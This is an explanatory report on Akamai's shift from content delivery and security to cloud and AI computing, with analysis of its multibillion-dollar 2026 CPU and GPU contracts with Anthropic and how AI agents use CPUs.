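# Akamai's shift from content delivery to AI cloud, and its contracts with Anthropic

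## What did Akamai sell before cloud computing, and why did it need something new?

Akamai Technologies is an internet company based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with more than 11,000 employees. It started in 1998 as a content delivery network (CDN), a network of servers that keeps copies of web content near users so that it loads faster. Later it added security products, which protect websites and company networks against attack. Since buying the cloud provider Linode in 2022, it has also built a business called Cloud Infrastructure Services (CIS), which rents out computing, storage and networking.

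CIS is the smallest of these businesses, but in 2026 it won by far the largest contracts in Akamai's history. In May, a customer that press reports identified as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, committed to spend $1.8 billion over seven years. In September, Anthropic committed a further $11.6 billion, also over seven years. *What Akamai Technologies (AKAM) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Lincoln, 2026) puts the year's multiyear customer commitments at more than $14 billion. Akamai's total revenue in 2025 was $4.2 billion.

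### One request through the network

Suppose a shop keeps its website on a single server in Boston, and somebody in Jakarta opens the home page. Without a content delivery network (CDN), every picture on the page has to travel from Boston to Jakarta, which makes the page slow. Every visitor also uses the same server, which is a worse problem because the server fails when the shop most needs it. *Globally Distributed Content Delivery*, an early paper by Dilley, Maggs and other Akamai engineers, describes what happens in a "flash crowd", when a site suddenly becomes popular. The requests overwhelm its web server, its bandwidth or the systems that process its transactions, and the site crashes or slows to a crawl.

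With a CDN, the browser first asks the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, for the numeric address that matches the shop's name. The shop's DNS entry contains an alias that points to an Akamai domain name, so the request goes to one of Akamai's DNS servers, which chooses the address to return. According to lectureweb's *Content Delivery*, a set of course notes, the choice depends on the user's location, the site requested, the servers' health and load, and the condition of the network between them. The visitor in Jakarta gets the address of a machine in or near Jakarta.

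The browser then connects to that machine as if it were the shop's. Akamai's customer documentation calls this nearby machine an "edge server" and the shop's own machine in Boston the "origin server". If the edge server has a stored copy of the page that is still valid, it sends it at once. Fastly's *How a content delivery network works*, an explainer from a rival, uses the standard terms "cache hit" for this case and "cache miss" for when there is no such copy. On a miss, the edge server fetches the content from the origin, passes it on and normally keeps a copy, so that the next visitor in Jakarta gets a hit.

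Video works in much the same way but involves far more data. A player usually requests a film in pieces a few seconds long, each a separate file that the edge server can store. Some content, such as a bank balance, is useless as a stored copy, so requests for it have to go to the origin. Akamai also sells help with these requests. *End user mapping* (2015), a paper by Akamai researchers, shows an "overlay transport" between the origin and the servers near users, alongside the mapping system that directs each user to a server.

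The shop pays for all of this, at no charge to the visitor, and its bill depends on traffic. Most Akamai customers sign contracts for a year or longer, commit to a minimum level of spending, and pay extra for usage beyond it.

### From MIT to 4,300 locations

Akamai came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its founders wanted to deliver web content without congestion, according to The Next Web's *Akamai's stock had its best day in 22 years*. When Dilley and colleagues wrote their paper in the early 2000s, the company had more than 12,000 servers in over 1,000 networks. It put the servers inside other companies' networks to be close to users, because a copy stored with a user's own internet provider hardly has to travel.

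On Akamai's earnings call of May 7, 2026, its chief executive, Tom Leighton, said the company's network had 4,300 locations across 700 cities and 130 countries, according to the transcript in AllMind's *AKAM Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Each location is a point of presence, a site where a network operator keeps servers close to users. Most are far smaller than the huge data centers now associated with AI. The number of locations indicates very little about how much computing happens at each.

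### Why delivery stopped growing

Delivery revenue is roughly traffic multiplied by price, and the price keeps falling. For example, if a broadcaster's traffic grows by 15% in a year and it renews its contract at a price per gigabyte that is 25% lower, its bill drops by about 14%, even though Akamai delivers more data. Delivery revenue grows only when traffic growth more than offsets the price cuts, and in recent years it hasn't.

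Akamai's delivery revenue fell 15% from $1.542 billion in 2023 to $1.318 billion in 2024, then 5% to $1.257 billion in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The company attributes the decline mainly to lower prices at renewal, which it puts down to competition. Fraser's introduction to Akamai's network lists Cloudflare and Fastly among its competitors. Because a stored film is the same whichever CDN delivers it, a large customer can spread its traffic over several CDNs and shift it towards the cheapest. This is presumably why The Next Web calls the business a commodity.

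Akamai also loses business when customers deliver some or all of their content themselves. The biggest websites have enough traffic to justify building their own networks, which Akamai calls "do-it-yourself" in its report. In 2024 one large social media company delivered more of its own content to save money, and its traffic on Akamai's network shrank. Media and gaming companies, the heaviest users of delivery, have also been reducing their traffic to cut costs. Akamai's most valuable customers are therefore the ones most able to do without it. Many of Akamai's costs are fixed in the short run, so when revenue falls short, profit falls by a larger percentage.

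Delivery revenue fell more slowly in 2025, partly because traffic growth improved, as Akamai reports, and partly because the company had taken over customer contracts from other delivery providers. It acquired contracts from StackPath and Lumen in 2023 and from Edgio, which was in bankruptcy, in December 2024. Without the revenue from such purchases, delivery revenue would have fallen by more than 5% in 2025. Edgio's bankruptcy also suggests that Akamai's trouble is shared across the industry and that better management alone would not have fixed it.

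In the first quarter of 2026, Akamai's revenue from "delivery and other cloud applications" fell 7% from a year earlier, to $389 million (Akamai, 2026). Akamai had just introduced this category, which mixes delivery with some older software products, so the many accounts that describe the 7% as a fall in delivery are slightly inaccurate. Akamai's finance chief, Ed McGowan, attributed the drop to the "wrap-around" effect of the Edgio purchase, presumably meaning that the newly bought contracts had raised revenue in early 2025 and made the comparison harder. He expected the decline to ease, and Lincoln reports that by the third quarter the same line was down 3%, at $391 million.

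### Security becomes the largest line

The edge server that answers requests for a shop is also a good place to stop attackers, because their requests arrive there too. McGowan says Akamai's largest security product is a web application firewall, which inspects incoming requests and blocks those that look like attempts to exploit a flaw in the site. Other products detect bots or absorb denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a site with requests until it fails.

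A widely spread network helps a great deal against traffic floods. Leighton argued on the May call that a firewall in 4,300 locations can catch the traffic where it enters the internet, before it converges on the target. He was promoting Akamai's product, but the mechanism is sound. A million requests per second would overwhelm a single site, but split among several thousand sites, they are a modest load for each.

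Security revenue had already overtaken delivery revenue by 2023, when it reached $1.765 billion. It grew by 16% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Akamai (2026) reported the following revenue for the full year 2025; the shares and the figures for other cloud applications are calculated from its results.

| Business line | 2025 revenue | Share of total | Growth on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | $2.243 billion | 53.3% | 10% |
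| Delivery | $1.257 billion | 29.9% | −5% |
| Cloud computing | $708 million | 16.8% | 12% |
| – CIS | $314 million | 7.5% | 36% |
| – other cloud applications | $394 million | 9.4% | about −1% |
| Total | $4.208 billion | 100% | 5% |

So by 2025 the company that had made its name in delivery earned more than half its money from security. Why wasn't that enough?

Akamai needed something new partly because falling delivery revenue offset much of the growth in security. In 2024 security revenue rose by $277 million, but delivery revenue fell by $224 million, about four-fifths as much. Delivery revenue fell by only $61 million in 2025, but security added less that year too. Security's growth is also uneven. Two newer product groups, one that protects the interfaces through which programs exchange data and one that divides a company's internal network so that an intruder can't move around in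 it, together grew by 43% to $293 million, while the rest of security grew by only about 6%. Akamai strengthened the first group by buying Neosec in 2023 and Noname Security in 2024. According to the annual report, price pressure at renewal, a long-standing problem in delivery, now affects some security products too.

In May 2026, McGowan expected security revenue to grow that year at a high single-digit rate, and revenue from delivery and the other cloud applications to shrink at a mid-single-digit rate. If those rates were 8% and 5%, the two lines together would add a little under $100 million to 2025 revenue, increasing the company's total by just over 2%. He forecast growth of at least 50% for CIS, and 50% would add about $157 million to its 2025 revenue of $314 million. CIS, with 7.5% of the company's 2025 revenue, would then supply around 60% of its growth, before the large contracts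 with Anthropic had brought in much revenue.

Akamai was not in danger. Its operations produced $1.5 billion of cash in 2025, and delivery revenue, though shrinking, was still four times that of CIS. Operating income fell from $637 million in 2023 to $567 million in 2025, partly because of the rising cost of data center space and servers for the cloud business. But Akamai lacked a large product whose sales were growing quickly.

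### What it means to rent out computers

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and networking in someone else's data center and using them over the internet instead of buying machines. On a CDN, Akamai's own software delivers copies of a customer's files, whereas cloud customers can run almost any program of their own on Akamai's machines. This business competes with the "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services. But the hyperscalers are also all Akamai customers, Leighton said in a May 2026 television interview available on Dailymotion.

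The machines use two main kinds of processor. A central processing unit (CPU) is a general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software, such as an operating system, a database or a web server. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does the same simple arithmetic on many numbers in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit AI models, because training and running a model is mostly this kind of arithmetic. Akamai has bought GPUs in recent years and rents them out for AI and video processing. Its delivery and security services, though, run on CPUs, which it has bought and operated at scale since the beginning. The $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic is for CPU work.

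A cloud commitment is the amount a customer has contracted to spend, and Akamai can count it as revenue only as it provides the service. The $1.8 billion commitment of May 2026 averages about $257 million a year over its seven years, but McGowan expected only $20 million to $25 million from it in the last quarter of 2026, while Akamai was still bringing the capacity into service.

The run rate of a contract is the revenue it brings in per year once all its capacity is in service. For the contracts that Akamai signed in 2026 the company estimates a combined run rate of about $2.2 billion, which it expects to reach by the end of 2028, Lincoln reports. That is nearly as much as the whole security line earned in 2025. (The phrase has a looser use as well, in which somebody takes the recent revenue of a whole business and scales it up to a year. MarketBeat's *Akamai Technologies Highlights $400M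 Cloud Run Rate, Edge AI Inference Push* (2026) uses it in that sense for CIS.)

Akamai has to buy machines before it can sell cloud computing on them. Spending on long-lived assets such as servers and data center equipment is called capital expenditure. The company pays for the equipment when it buys it, but deducts the cost from profit gradually over the years the equipment is in use. A cloud business needs much more capital expenditure per dollar of sales than a CDN does. Akamai's capital expenditure was $206 million, or 19% of revenue, in the first quarter of 2026 and $464 million, or 41%, in the third quarter.

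## How did Akamai build a cloud business, and who bought from it?

Akamai entered cloud computing by buying Linode, a cloud company founded in 2003. It agreed in February 2022 to pay about $900 million. SiliconANGLE's *Akamai pays $900M to acquire AWS cloud infrastructure rival Linode* (2022) describes Linode as an alternative to the big public clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Akamai completed the purchase on March 21 (Akamai, 2022).

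### What the $900 million bought

Linode's main product was the virtual machine, a computer that exists only as software. A developer uses a web page to choose a location, size and operating system. Linode's software then sets aside part of a physical server's processor, memory and storage, and the developer can soon log in and install almost anything. Several customers share each physical server without seeing one another's data.

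Akamai had a network and many customers, but its closest product to a cloud computing service was EdgeWorkers, which lets customers run short scripts on the edge servers, for instance to show different versions of a page to visitors from different countries. Akamai still counts EdgeWorkers in Cloud Infrastructure Services (CIS), which also includes its Linode-based computing and storage products and other companies' software that runs on its cloud.

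Akamai (2022) expected Linode's 2022 revenue to be about $100 million, so the price was roughly nine times annual revenue. Akamai structured the deal as an asset purchase, which it expected to produce tax savings over 15 years that it valued at about $120 million. Those savings would reduce the effective price to about $780 million.

Akamai had a simple commercial reason to sell computing. Leighton said on the May 2026 call that the large companies that already buy delivery and security from Akamai spend at least ten times as much on computing. He also said that a distributed platform for computing and AI had been the strategy all along. That seems only half right. The 2022 announcement sets out a plan to offer computing "from cloud to edge", but it mentions the metaverse and not AI, and the purchase closed eight months before ChatGPT came out.

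### What runs where

Akamai's existing network was less useful for cloud computing than its size suggests. McGowan said in May that delivery and security need little electricity, usually some kilowatts per site and perhaps a megawatt or two at the biggest. A typical core site for cloud computing has 5 to 10 megawatts, with room to grow to 20 or 30, so Akamai had to rent space in larger data centers. By March 2026, it had a full cloud service in 41 of them (Akamai, 2026).

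At its other sites, customers can run only smaller programs. A function is a short program that starts when a request arrives and stops once it has answered. A container packages a program with everything it needs, so that it works the same way on any machine. The transcript in AllMind has Leighton giving these figures in May:

| What a customer can run | Where |
|---|---|
| Functions | All 4,300 locations |
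| Containers | Well over 100 cities |
| Full cloud service, including virtual machines | Several dozen cities |
| Full cloud service with the newest GPUs | A couple of dozen cities |

Only small programs, called functions, can run in all 4,300 locations that Akamai advertises. Customers who want to run an AI model on the newest GPUs can choose from about two dozen cities. The hyperscalers also have data centers in dozens of cities, so Akamai's network is far more spread out than theirs for small programs but may be no closer to users for the heaviest work.

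Akamai plans to narrow this gap. Leighton said the container service could run in all 700 of the network's cities, and in August he said he expected more cities to get GPUs.

### Inference and agents

In October 2025 Akamai launched Akamai Inference Cloud. Inference means running a trained AI model to produce answers. The service runs on hardware from NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, as Akamai (2025) announced with its third-quarter results. At an NVIDIA conference in March 2026, Akamai said it was installing thousands of RTX PRO 6000 GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. It also presented its network as an "AI grid", by analogy with the electricity grid. In an AI grid, software sends each job to the most efficient hardware available, as close to the user as possible.

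Suppose a shopper asks a retailer's website which tent would suit a winter trip. A function at the nearest location could check that the request is genuine, and a container in a nearby city could look up which tents are in stock. A model on a GPU, perhaps in another city, would then write the answer. Many requests wouldn't need the GPU, such as a question about opening hours, which the function could answer by itself. Because of such differences, Leighton says, every application needs its own mix of CPUs and GPUs.

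The later products are for AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. By the end of November 2026, Akamai's website listed an Agent Sandbox among its cloud products. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. An agent can test the code it writes there, which limits the damage if the code is faulty or malicious. Akamai lists the sandbox next to its functions service and separately from its inference product, which suggests that it regards the sandbox as ordinary computing rather than a way to run models.

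### When does being nearby help?

Akamai's two main reasons for placing computers near users are that answers arrive sooner and moving data costs less. Each reason holds for some workloads, which we can identify with simple arithmetic.

A company choosing a cloud for its Indonesian users would normally compare Akamai's site in Jakarta with a hyperscaler's data center in a place like Singapore, about 900 kilometers away. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the Jakarta site would save only about 9 milliseconds per round trip. The saving would be much larger compared with a data center in Boston, roughly 16,000 kilometers away, because that round trip takes at least 160 milliseconds, versus a millisecond or two within Jakarta. But a company wouldn't normally consider Boston for Indonesian users.

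Whether anybody notices the delay depends on how long the computing takes. If a large model needs five seconds to write a long answer, 9 milliseconds is less than 0.2% of the wait, and even the full 160 milliseconds is only about 3%. But if a small model takes 10 milliseconds to judge whether a payment looks fraudulent, the 9-millisecond trip takes about as long as the computing. Distance also matters when a program makes many trips. One that queries a database 100 times in a row would lose almost a second at 9 milliseconds per query, so it needs to be near the database, wherever the user is.

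On the second-quarter earnings call on August 6 (Akamai, 2026), Leighton gave the example of a robot. Its cameras produce video, a nearby GPU interprets it, and an AI model sends back an instruction. If the robot is a driverless car going at 100 kilometers per hour, it travels 2.8 meters in 100 milliseconds but only 28 centimeters in 10. This is probably the strongest case for nearby computing, because there is a lot of data and the answer is urgent. But a mobile connection can drop at any moment, so the car needs enough computing power on board to brake by itself, and only less urgent decisions can safely go over the network.

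Cloud providers usually charge for egress, meaning data that leaves their network. Leighton says that egress costs Akamai much less than it costs its competitors because Akamai already runs such a large delivery network. This matters a lot for video but very little for text. An hour of video at 5 megabits per second is 2.25 gigabytes, as much data as 750,000 chatbot answers of 500 words, or about 3 kilobytes, each.

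Cheap egress doesn't really depend on nearby computing, either. Akamai connects its locations through its own long-distance network, so a single large data center on that network should also have cheap egress.

Some workloads gain nothing from being spread across many locations, and others run worse. Thousands of GPUs training a large model constantly exchange intermediate results, so they should sit side by side. They also don't need to be near users, because no user is waiting for an answer. A company that analyzes its sales records overnight doesn't care where the machines are, as long as they are cheap.

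Spreading GPUs out can also leave more of them idle. Suppose 20 cities each need 10 GPUs at their busiest hour but only 4 on average. Separate sites would need 200 GPUs. A single shared site could use fewer, perhaps just over 80 if the cities are in different time zones and their busy hours rarely coincide. GPUs are so expensive that this saving could easily outweigh a few milliseconds of extra delay.

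Leighton accepts part of this. He said in August that training may be most efficient in a central location, and that Akamai is not in the business of training the giant "foundation models". It does offer its machines for training small and medium-sized models.

### The smaller customers

Akamai describes some customers on its earnings calls without naming them. Several of them may value having computing close to their users. A cloud provider in Asia uses Akamai's GPUs to stream live video with little delay, and an American company uses them for a voice assistant, where users notice even a short pause. An Indian company analyzes video for retailers.

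Other customers seem to have chosen Akamai mainly for its price. A patent-research service in Singapore moved its inference from a hyperscaler to Akamai and, by Akamai's account, got 30% better performance and cut its infrastructure costs by 20%. A communications provider in India wanted to escape unpredictable bills. Leighton mentioned cost in three of the six examples he gave in August. In one of the other three, an AI software company in India chose Akamai over a hyperscaler for a $12 million contract to generate images. Leighton was picking successes, so his examples can't show how often customers choose Akamai over a hyperscaler.

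Shih, an analyst at Structure Research, linked Akamai's growth in cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025 to new customers abroad and in the "hyperscale category" (*Akamai reports 3Q25 results; cloud infrastructure growth, AI inferencing opportunity opening up*, 2025). So Akamai apparently rents computing to some companies that have vast data centers of their own.

Customers can rent Akamai's machines on demand, paying by the hour or by the token (a small unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model processes). Or they can commit to a fixed amount of capacity for several years at a lower price. McGowan said that most customers prefer to commit because GPUs are scarce and they want guaranteed access. Commitments also assure Akamai that it will have paying customers for the machines before it buys them. Most of the growth in CIS now comes from these commitments.

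### Three large contracts

The first of the large contracts dates from February 2025 and is worth over $100 million. That was a lot for a cloud business with about $230 million in revenue in 2024.

In February 2026 Akamai announced another contract, worth $200 million over four years, with a customer it described only as a major American technology company at the forefront of AI. It published technical details on March 5. The customer gets a cluster of several thousand Blackwell GPUs in one data center that can supply a lot of power to a small area. Akamai called it one of the world's largest clusters of those GPUs.

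The network inside the cluster is "non-blocking", meaning all the machines can exchange data at full speed at the same time, and "lossless", meaning it doesn't drop data when it is busy. Many machines can also read from the same storage at once. Features like these matter much more when many GPUs work together on one job than when each GPU answers separate requests from users. One such job is fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a narrower set of data. Akamai said at the time that the Blackwell GPUs it was buying were for "AI R&D, fine-tuning, and post-training optimization".

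This contract is hard to reconcile with the argument for placing computing near users. The GPUs are all in one place, so they can be close to only a few of the world's users, and the customer evidently accepted this. Akamai says the contract also includes other services on its distributed cloud, but the cluster is clearly the main part.

The contract shows that a customer can spend $200 million with Akamai for reasons other than nearness, though nearness may still matter to the streaming companies and voice assistants. When an analyst asked in May whether the $1.8 billion contract would be highly distributed or run from fewer than ten data centers, Leighton declined to say.

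McGowan told analysts in August that Akamai could serve West Coast customers from a site a couple of hundred miles away, in a state with cheaper power. Two hundred miles (about 320 kilometers) adds roughly 3 milliseconds to a round trip, which he apparently expects customers to accept in return for a lower price.

Akamai's ability to get GPUs, power and space while all three are scarce probably matters more in the big contracts. In August its GPUs were sold out. Its history in content delivery helps here, though not in the way it advertises. Akamai has dealt with data center companies all over the world for decades, and they regard it as a tenant that pays. It also asks for 5 to 20 megawatts at a time, which data center builders can supply far more easily than the gigawatt sites now common in AI.

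The third contract, which Akamai announced in August 2026, is worth more than $600 million over four years. The customer is an American technology company, new to Akamai, that will use the GPUs to develop robots. McGowan expected no significant revenue from the contract in 2026 and a gradual increase throughout 2027.

This contract is for developing robots, which doesn't require a nearby GPU the way operating the robot in Leighton's example does. Developers train their models on recordings and simulations, and they can do that anywhere. If the company later sells robots in many cities, it may want computing power close to them, which Akamai would be well placed to provide.

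Together the two GPU contracts of 2026 average $200 million a year, nearly two-thirds of what the whole of CIS earned in 2025.

### How the commitments add up to $2.8 billion

Akamai (2026) said in August that it had signed multiyear CIS contracts worth over $2.8 billion since the start of the year. The three that it had announced individually come to less:

| Contract | Value |
|---|---|
| GPU cluster, announced in February | $200 million |
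| AI developer reported to be Anthropic, announced in May | $1.8 billion |
| Robotics company, announced in August | more than $600 million |
| Sum | about $2.6 billion |

That leaves about $200 million of the $2.8 billion unexplained, depending on how far the robotics contract exceeds $600 million. The February 2025 contract can't fill the gap, because it belongs to the previous year and is too small. The most likely explanation is smaller contracts. The results release attributes the total to "numerous customers", and the $12 million contract in India would be one of them if it runs for more than a year. On the call, however, McGowan described the $2.8 billion as "recently announced major wins", which would leave out the smaller customers. The wording of the release is probably more careful. Akamai announced the $200 million contract with its 2025 results, so it may have signed it before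 the end of that year. If it did, and if the total excludes that contract, the gap is around $400 million.

Anthropic's $11.6 billion contract in September raised the total to about $14.4 billion. If Anthropic was also the customer in May, as reported, it accounts for about 93% of that total.

### Revenue so far

Very little of this money had arrived by the fall of 2026. Akamai usually can't start counting revenue from a large contract until six to nine months after signing. The figures below come from Akamai's results, except those for the third quarter of 2026, which come from the release as carried by Targeted News Service. Growth on the previous quarter is calculated from these figures.

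| Quarter | CIS revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $68 million | about 30% | – |
| Q2 2025 | $71 million | 30% | 6% |
| Q3 2025 | $81 million | 39% | 13% |
| Q4 2025 | $94 million | 45% | 16% |
| Q1 2026 | $95 million | 40% | about 1% |
| Q2 2026 | $99 million | 39% | 5% |
| Q3 2026 | $109 million | 34% | 10% |

Growth sped up during 2025, as Leighton noted on the *AKAM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. It then slowed for three quarters in a row, even as Akamai was announcing the biggest contracts in its history. Revenue barely rose between the end of 2025 and the start of 2026. One reason for the slow summer was that a shipment of GPUs due in the second quarter arrived a few weeks late, in July, which delayed revenue from customers who had already signed up for them.

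In August McGowan still expected CIS revenue to grow by at least 50% in 2026, from $314 million to about $471 million. CIS brought in $303 million in the first three quarters, so it would need about $168 million in the fourth, over 50% more than in the third. The $1.8 billion contract was to supply only $20 million to $25 million of that increase. Other customers would have to supply at least about $34 million, and McGowan was counting largely on those who had reserved the delayed GPUs.

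## What did Anthropic agree to buy in May and in September 2026?

Anthropic's $11.6 billion order of September 2026 falls under a general agreement it signed with Akamai on May 5. The agreement sets the rules for later purchases. Each purchase is a separate order, called a project plan, that sets the capacity, term and payments. Anthropic can therefore buy more computing without negotiating a new general agreement.

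### The May contract

On May 7, two days after signing the general agreement, Akamai announced in its first-quarter results that a "leading frontier model provider" based in the United States had committed to spend $1.8 billion on CIS over seven years. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and only a handful of American companies develop them.

The contract was Akamai's largest until then, according to The Next Web, and nine times the size of its February GPU contract. It was expected to bring in its first revenue, $20 million to $25 million, in the fourth quarter of 2026. That is about a third of what the contract should bring in during an average quarter, and about half a percent of the $4.445 billion to $4.55 billion in total revenue that Akamai was forecasting for 2026.

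Akamai's release doesn't specify the hardware, and CIS includes both CPUs and GPUs. The contract may be mainly for CPUs, since Akamai mentioned GPUs when it announced its other two large contracts of 2026, and Anthropic's September order was for CPUs. Anthropic was also getting GPUs in much larger numbers elsewhere. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had signed up for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, with more than 220,000 GPUs. But none of this is strong evidence, because AI companies often buy GPUs from several suppliers at once.

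### Was the customer really Anthropic?

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) identified Anthropic as the customer on May 8, citing people familiar with the matter who spoke anonymously because the information wasn't public. They said Anthropic needed the computing to meet surging demand for its AI software. Anthropic declined to comment, and Akamai would not add to what it had already disclosed.

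Akamai does not seem to have explicitly named the May customer since then, but there is little doubt that it was Anthropic, as Bloomberg's sources said. Akamai's Form 8-K of September 24, a notice that companies listed in the United States file after major events, dates its general agreement with Anthropic to May 5. Two days after that date, Akamai announced the $1.8 billion commitment from an American developer of frontier models, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that developer were a different company. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership*, also describes the September contract as an expanded deal, which implies an earlier one.

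Akamai was able to leave Anthropic's name out of its May announcement probably because the contract, though large, still counted as an ordinary sale. American securities rules generally don't require a company to file contracts it signs in the ordinary course of business, unless the business depends heavily on them. The September contract is worth almost three times Akamai's 2025 revenue, and it came with a warrant, which gives Anthropic the right to buy Akamai shares at a fixed price. It would have been hard for Akamai to disclose those terms without naming Anthropic.

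### The September contract

Akamai and Anthropic signed two project plans on Friday, September 18. Akamai announced them the following Thursday, the last of the four business days that companies have to report a major agreement of this kind. KSL's *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*, which carries a Reuters report, gives the day of the announcement as the day of signing, but the Form 8-K is the better source for the date.

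Anthropic gets dedicated CPU capacity and managed support under the two plans, which are together worth about $11.6 billion. Dedicated capacity means machines that Akamai sets aside for one customer, unlike the shared servers of an ordinary cloud service. The customer normally pays for them even when they are idle, so Anthropic loses money if it needs fewer CPUs than it ordered. Managed support presumably means that Akamai's staff keep the machines running.

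Each plan's seven-year term starts when its service starts, so the payments will probably be spread over more than seven years. If the second service started six months after the first, for example, the contract would run for seven and a half years, and Akamai would receive the full yearly amount only while both services were running.

Under this rule, a late start also moves the end date later, so Akamai wouldn't lose the payments it would miss under a contract with a fixed end date. If both services started six months late, around $830 million of revenue would be delayed, but Akamai could still earn it at the end of the term. In the meantime, Akamai would have to cover the cost of equipment that wasn't earning anything, and Anthropic might treat a long delay as a breach of contract.

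None of this money was due soon. KSL reports that Akamai left its 2026 revenue forecast unchanged, because it first has to buy and install the equipment, at a cost of about $5.5 billion.

### Does the $11.6 billion include the $1.8 billion?

The $11.6 billion September contract does not include the $1.8 billion contract from May. According to KSL, the September contract adds to the $2.8 billion of earlier 2026 contracts, which include the one from May. The year's total of more than $14 billion is consistent with this, since the total would be only about $12.6 billion if the September figure included the May contract.

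Anthropic's commitments therefore total about $13.4 billion. While both contracts are running, they should bring Akamai an average of about $1.9 billion a year, or about 45% of its 2025 revenue.

This is consistent with the run rate of about $2.2 billion a year that Akamai expects from its 2026 contracts. The yearly averages of the two Anthropic contracts and the two GPU contracts add up to about $2.1 billion. The rest could come from smaller contracts. A contract's yearly average is also a little below its run rate if it brings in less while Akamai is still adding capacity, as the May contract does.

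### The optional $9 billion

Some accounts of the September contract give a much larger figure. Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic* puts the potential total at approximately $20 billion, because Anthropic could buy up to $9 billion more, in steps of $3 billion, over the seven-year term. Each step would be larger than all the multiyear cloud contracts Akamai had announced in 2026 before September.

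Both companies must agree on the terms of each further purchase that would make up this $9 billion, Telecompaper reports. Anthropic therefore hasn't committed to spend the money, and it can't insist on buying at a price fixed in advance, as the holder of a financial option could. If CPUs are scarce in 2028 and Anthropic wants another $3 billion of capacity, for example, Akamai could ask for a higher price, or refuse because it has no space. If CPUs are plentiful, Anthropic could demand a discount or buy from someone else.

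Anthropic has an incentive to spend the $9 billion, because each $3 billion purchase would give it the right to buy more Akamai shares under the warrant. That makes Akamai somewhat more attractive than a rival with the same prices. But the $9 billion isn't guaranteed revenue, and calling this a $20 billion contract seems misleading.

### How firm is the $11.6 billion?

The $11.6 billion is much firmer, but Anthropic's payments depend on whether Akamai delivers the capacity and keeps it available.

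Availability is the share of time that a customer can use the machines. Cloud contracts usually set a minimum percentage and reduce the customer's bill if the provider falls short. A service with 99.9% availability can be down for almost nine hours a year, and one with 99% for more than three and a half days. The September contract averages about $4.5 million a day once both services are running, so even a short failure of the whole system could be expensive, though a failure at one site among several would cost less.

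The contract can also end early in three situations:

- **A material outage.** A serious enough failure would let Anthropic leave altogether, rather than just pay less for the time it lost. A lot depends on what counts as "material".
- **An unremedied breach.** This means that one side breaks the contract and doesn't put things right. Contracts normally allow a set period for repairs, so a first mistake is rarely fatal.
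- **A competitor of Anthropic taking control of Akamai.** Anthropic wouldn't want a rival to run machines that it relies on, or to learn how much computing it uses and when.

The third situation could affect Akamai's own future. A large technology company that develops AI models might want to buy Akamai for its network and data center space, but it would risk losing Akamai's biggest customer. It also isn't always obvious who counts as a competitor. Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, but Google is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers.

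Akamai planned to file the contract with its quarterly report (Form 10-Q) for the third quarter. The contract's exact definitions matter more than the summary in the Form 8-K, but securities rules allow a company to black out details, commonly prices, that are not material to investors and that it treats as confidential.

Going by the summary, Anthropic can't leave the contract just because it needs fewer CPUs than it expected or because another provider offers them for less. This is valuable to Akamai because it has to buy the equipment before it gets paid. Unlike Akamai's large delivery customers, Anthropic won't have a renewal to bargain over for seven years.

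The remaining risk is that Anthropic can't pay. It has also promised money to many other companies. KSL reports that in August 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion on computing from Nscale, a cloud provider with a data center campus in West Virginia. That is nearly four times the value of the September contract with Akamai. If Anthropic's revenue fell well short of its plans, it might end up renegotiating even a contract it had no right to cancel.

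### The two contracts compared

| | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $1.8 billion | about $11.6 billion |
| Yearly average over seven years | $257 million | $1.66 billion |
| Customer | unnamed by Akamai, almost certainly Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Hardware | not specified in the announcement | dedicated CPU capacity, with managed support |
| Signing | general agreement on May 5 | two project plans on September 18 |
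| Announcement | May 7 | September 24 |
| Start | first revenue expected in the fourth quarter of 2026 | each seven-year term starts with its own service |
| Effect on 2026 revenue | $20 million to $25 million | no change to the forecast |
| Further purchases | none announced | up to $9 billion, on terms still to be agreed |
| Conditions | not specified in the announcement | payment depends on delivery and availability; early end possible after a material outage, an unremedied breach or a takeover of Akamai by a competitor of Anthropic |

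## Why does an AI company need so many CPUs, and why buy them from Akamai?

Anthropic's models run on GPUs and similar chips, but its September order is for CPUs, most likely because of AI agents. An agent uses a model to produce each instruction and ordinary programs to carry it out. Those programs run on CPUs, so an AI company needs more CPUs as people give agents more work.

### One bug fix, step by step

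Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers tax twice. A CPU first sets up a sandbox and copies the shop's code into it. A program called a harness, which also runs on a CPU, then passes messages between the model and the sandbox.

The model's part in the task is short. A CPU turns the request into tokens, and the model, on a GPU, produces a command, such as one to search the code for the word "tax". The command is only text, so nothing happens until the harness sends it to the sandbox. A CPU there runs the search and returns a list of files, which the harness adds to the conversation before calling the model again. The agent may then open a file, change a line, run the shop's tests and read the error message, and may repeat these steps dozens of times before the tests pass.

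The GPU can work on other users' requests while the tests run. While the model writes, the sandbox's CPU is mostly idle, but the sandbox still takes up memory because the agent will need the half-finished work stored there at the next step. Moving the tests to the GPU wouldn't help, because a typical program is a series of small decisions, each depending on the last, and a GPU could do little of that work in parallel.

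### How much of an agent's time goes to CPUs?

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) timed five kinds of agent on two machines. Both had powerful CPUs, with 64 cores in one and 72 in the other, but the second machine had a much faster GPU. A core is a part of a CPU that can run a program by itself. The table gives the share of total time that four of the agents spent on their main CPU task.

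| Agent | Main CPU task | Share with slower GPU | Share with faster GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
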